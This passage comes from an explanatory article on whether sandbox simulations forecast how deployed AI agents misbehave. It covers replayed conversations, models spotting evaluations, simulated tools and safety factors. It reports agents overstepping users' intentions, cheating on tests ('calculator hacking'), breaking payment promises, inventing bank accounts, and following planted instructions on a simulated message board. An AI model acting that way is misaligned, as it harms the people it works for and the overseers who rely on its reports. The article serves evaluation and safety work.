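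Deployment also changes over time. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. So a sandbox that matches the buying agent's purchases in March may no longer match them in May.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Because the openings come from real users, they contain few of the cues that give away an invented scenario. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations. Its reasoning often cited exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out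 the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Two of the traditional evaluations, a prisoner's dilemma and a set named "Broken promises", seem closely related to cooperation. GPT-5.2 classed all of the roughly 300 transcripts from each as tests. However, when GPT-5.2 was taking those tests itself, a monitor found no run whose reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated.

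This is the best evidence so far that a builder can remove the signs of a test, but it does not show that simulated and real conversations are alike in every way. The classifier had to decide whether a conversation was a test, not whether a reply had been regenerated. Li and colleagues found that rewriting the last few messages leaves the earlier model's style in the rest. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 continues conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies, whereas in deployment it would have written them itself.

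### Simulating the tools

Agents that write software are harder to simulate, because their next input depends on files and services that change. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be realistic but could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies.

They took about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each. GPT-5.4 played the tools, with up to four kinds of help:

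- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable collection of calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A second copy of GPT-5.4 acted as a discriminator. It read the shared opening and two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the simulated ending passed as real in 11.6% of cases. With all four kinds of help, it passed in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

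The team also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This second check is more relevant to transfer because it compares the agent's behaviour rather than how its surroundings looked.

### Why fooling a discriminator is not enough

The bound on how far behaviour can differ requires an upper limit on the total variation distance d. A discriminator, like the transcript judges discussed earlier, gives only a lower limit. Suppose that real payment references end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, while simulated references end in a random digit. A discriminator that doesn't do the arithmetic will guess and score 50%. Yet with a few dozen references on each side, d is close to 1, and a buying agent that can run code could check the digits in a second.

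An average can also hide differences between kinds of session. If simulated endings passed as real in 90% of the sessions that edit files and 9% of those that use the network, the overall rate for equal numbers of each would be 49.5%, which is close to chance. Yet the discriminator would be separating simulated endings from real ones very well in both groups, with the labels reversed in the file-editing sessions.

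Only the best possible discriminator would give an upper limit. One way to play the game is to look at just the first ending and apply the best available test to it, which gives the right answer with probability (1 + d)/2. The best discriminator must do at least that well, so if it is right in a share a of cases, then

$$d \le 2a - 1$$

GPT-5.4 was right in 50.5% of cases. If it were the best possible discriminator, d would be at most 0.01, but nobody can show that a discriminator is the best possible.

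Williams and colleagues tried to make the test hard by alternating, over eight rounds, between improving the simulator's instructions and improving the discriminator's. This is better than using a fixed discriminator, but the simulator may still have adapted to whatever the discriminator's particular model overlooks. A fairer final test would use judges that played no part in the tuning, such as experienced programmers, a model from another company, and simple programs that compare the length and timing of replies.

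### Checking simulated tools against real ones

A builder can also compare a tool's simulated replies directly with its real ones. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of personal applications such as Slack and Instagram. They sent valid and deliberately faulty calls to the real tools, recorded the replies, and had a language model write a program that reproduced their pattern.

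The result was checked on 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, using 50 recorded interactions, half successful and half failed. Each comparison began with the simulator in the state the real application had been in. A simulator based only on the tools' documentation matched the real tool's success or failure in 58% of cases and rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls. The version based on recorded replies matched in 94% of cases and rejected 2 valid calls.

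That is a large improvement from a modest amount of recording. But with 3 errors in 50, the true error rate could be from about 1% to 17%. If 6% of calls gave a wrong result, 84% of runs with 30 calls would contain at least one, although real work would have a different mix of calls from this sample, in which half failed. Agreeing on whether a call succeeded is also a looser standard than matching the text of the reply. On one measure of word overlap, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions, the simulated replies scored 0.74.

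Wang and colleagues could restore the correct starting state because they already had the record of what happened. A firm that wants to forecast next month's purchases has no such record. They also checked only the tools, so their check cannot show whether an agent would behave the same way with both versions.

### What replay leaves out

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. It would show the buying agent's decision to withhold $40, but not the seller's complaint or the agent's answer. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for chat, where a grader can often recognise misbehaviour in a single message. But a broken promise takes at least two steps, because the agent has to make it and later fail to keep it.

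The openings also come from what people did with the old model. If a firm lets its agent negotiate credit for the first time, no past conversation shows how sellers will respond. The same problem arises between groups of users. In OpenAI's (2026) simulation of coding work inside the company, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as a sign of internal risk only, because outside customers use the model differently. Many of the earlier warnings that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 came from deployment simulation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

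Sandbox tests are likely to miss rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Researchers can look for such failures by oversampling risky situations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but they have to know which situations are risky.

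A sandbox can't reproduce some facts about the live world. A simulator with last month's records can generate a plausible bank balance, but its records won't show whether a particular seller shipped the goods this morning. Read-only access to the bank and the courier would supply some of the missing facts, but not the consequences of the agent's own actions, because a courier's website never shows a parcel that was ordered only in the simulation. The original session also becomes less useful once the new model acts differently from the old one.

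Finally, none of the 20 tracked behaviours concerns cooperation between agents. OpenAI tests some contact between agents separately. In one scenario for GPT-6 Astra, an agent with a browsing task can reach a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. The scenario measures whether an agent resists bad advice from strangers. That is useful in a buying agent, but an agent that passes could still fail to pay its suppliers.

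### A test with real money

For the $40 promise, the firm can avoid estimating d altogether and measure the gap in payment rates directly. It needs a few hundred real purchases, which can be ones that it would have made anyway. Each purchase order goes through three runs with the same model, harness, instructions and saved notes:

| Run | Who writes the seller's messages | What happens when the agent pays |
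|---|---|---|
| Simulated, before the real purchase | A simulator | A stub confirms the transfer |
| Real | The seller | Money leaves the account |
| Replayed, after the real purchase | Copied from the real run up to the agent's choice | A stub confirms the transfer |

The main result is the difference between the simulated and real payment rates. The replay helps explain this difference by separating its possible causes, as Williams and colleagues did with their two kinds of error. The agent has read the same text when it chooses in the replayed and real runs, so a gap between them larger than chance would suggest that the model's settings or the harness differed. A gap between the simulated and replayed runs would suggest that the simulated sellers and tools were the cause.

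Before the first real purchase, the firm should write down its forecast, what counts as paying, how long the agent has to pay, and which runs it will exclude. It should also decide how large a shortfall it can tolerate. A shortfall of 3 percentage points over 1,000 purchases could leave up to $1,200 more unpaid than expected from the sandbox results.

Running each order in both settings reduces the number of purchases required, because difficult orders are difficult in both. If the payment rate is 95% and the outcomes are unrelated, about 9.5% of pairs will disagree, meaning that the agent pays in one run and not in the other. Suppose that matching the orders lowers this to 6%. If there is truly no gap, the firm then needs about 520 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of more than 3 points, compared with about 830 purchases in each setting without pairing. (The figure of 400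 given earlier assumed that the two observed rates would come out exactly equal.)

The real purchases cost about $21,000, most of which buys goods the firm needs. If the agent pays in 95% of simulated runs and 94% of real ones, the 95% interval for the shortfall reaches 3.1 points, so the firm can't claim that the settings are equivalent within its margin. Checking the effect of an instruction, such as one to keep costs down, to the same margin would take about four times as many purchases.

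The firm also has to protect the sellers. When the agent's time runs out, a person can pay any seller it has left unpaid, as long as nothing in the agent's context mentions these backup payments. If a seller's thanks for the late payment ended up in the agent's notes, later purchases would no longer be comparable. Anthropic's Project Deal roughly followed this design, but it had only one real market.

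A frozen forecast is of little use unless the firm also reports every change to it. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation, and looked at the outcomes from 21 April. They then found an error that had made the difficult-prompts baseline look worse than it was. The simulation's advantage over that baseline seemed clear in the April version (p = 0.006) but was marginal after the correction (p = 0.047). They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the correction changed the conclusion.

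Their results suggest adding last quarter's real payment rate to the firm's forecast sheet. If the sandbox predicts no better than that rate, it is not worth running for routine monitoring, though the firm may still want it when it changes the model or the instructions.

### Safety factors

A firm that cannot show its sandbox is equivalent to deployment can allow for error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest multiplying the failure rate p from a simulation by a safety factor n and planning for a rate of p × n in deployment. The factor should be small for a well-checked simulation of a simple setting and larger for a complex one. They warn that adding detail to a simulation does not replace checking it, because a more elaborate simulation can look more realistic in general but be harder to match to any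 particular deployment.

Past forecasts offer a way to choose n. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, doubling the forecast would have covered the real rate in 15 cases and quadrupling it in 19. The remaining case, calculator hacking, would have required a factor of 21. If the buying agent withholds payment in 5% of sandbox runs, a firm using a factor of 4 would plan for 20%, or $8,000 in unpaid bills over 1,000 purchases. A factor of 21 would give 105%, which is impossible, so the sandbox result would tell the firm almost nothing about the worst case. These factors come from chat, so the firm should replace them with its own as soon as it has forecasts and outcomes to compare.

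Unlike the bound based on d, a safety factor has no proof behind it, and it is far more optimistic about rare failures. If the agent invents a bank account in 0.01% of sandbox runs, a factor of 4 gives 0.04%, while a distance of 0.04 would allow up to 4.01%. The factor assumes that deployment multiplies the rate of existing failures by a limited amount. It can't account for failures that never appear in the sandbox, because multiplying an observed rate of zero still gives zero. For those, the firm can at least start from the highest rate compatible with its data. If it sees no invented accounts in 1,000 runs, the true sandbox rate is probably below 0.3%, and a factor of 4 raises the planning figure to 1.2%.

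Reid and colleagues recommend a safety factor as part of staged testing, which moves from simple simulations to a realistic sandbox, then a small pilot, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the firm should find out why before it continues. The pilot can also mislead, because firms usually supervise it closely. If a manager approves every payment during the pilot, the records should show what the agent tried to do before the manager stepped in, so that the firm measures the agent's reliability and not the manager's.
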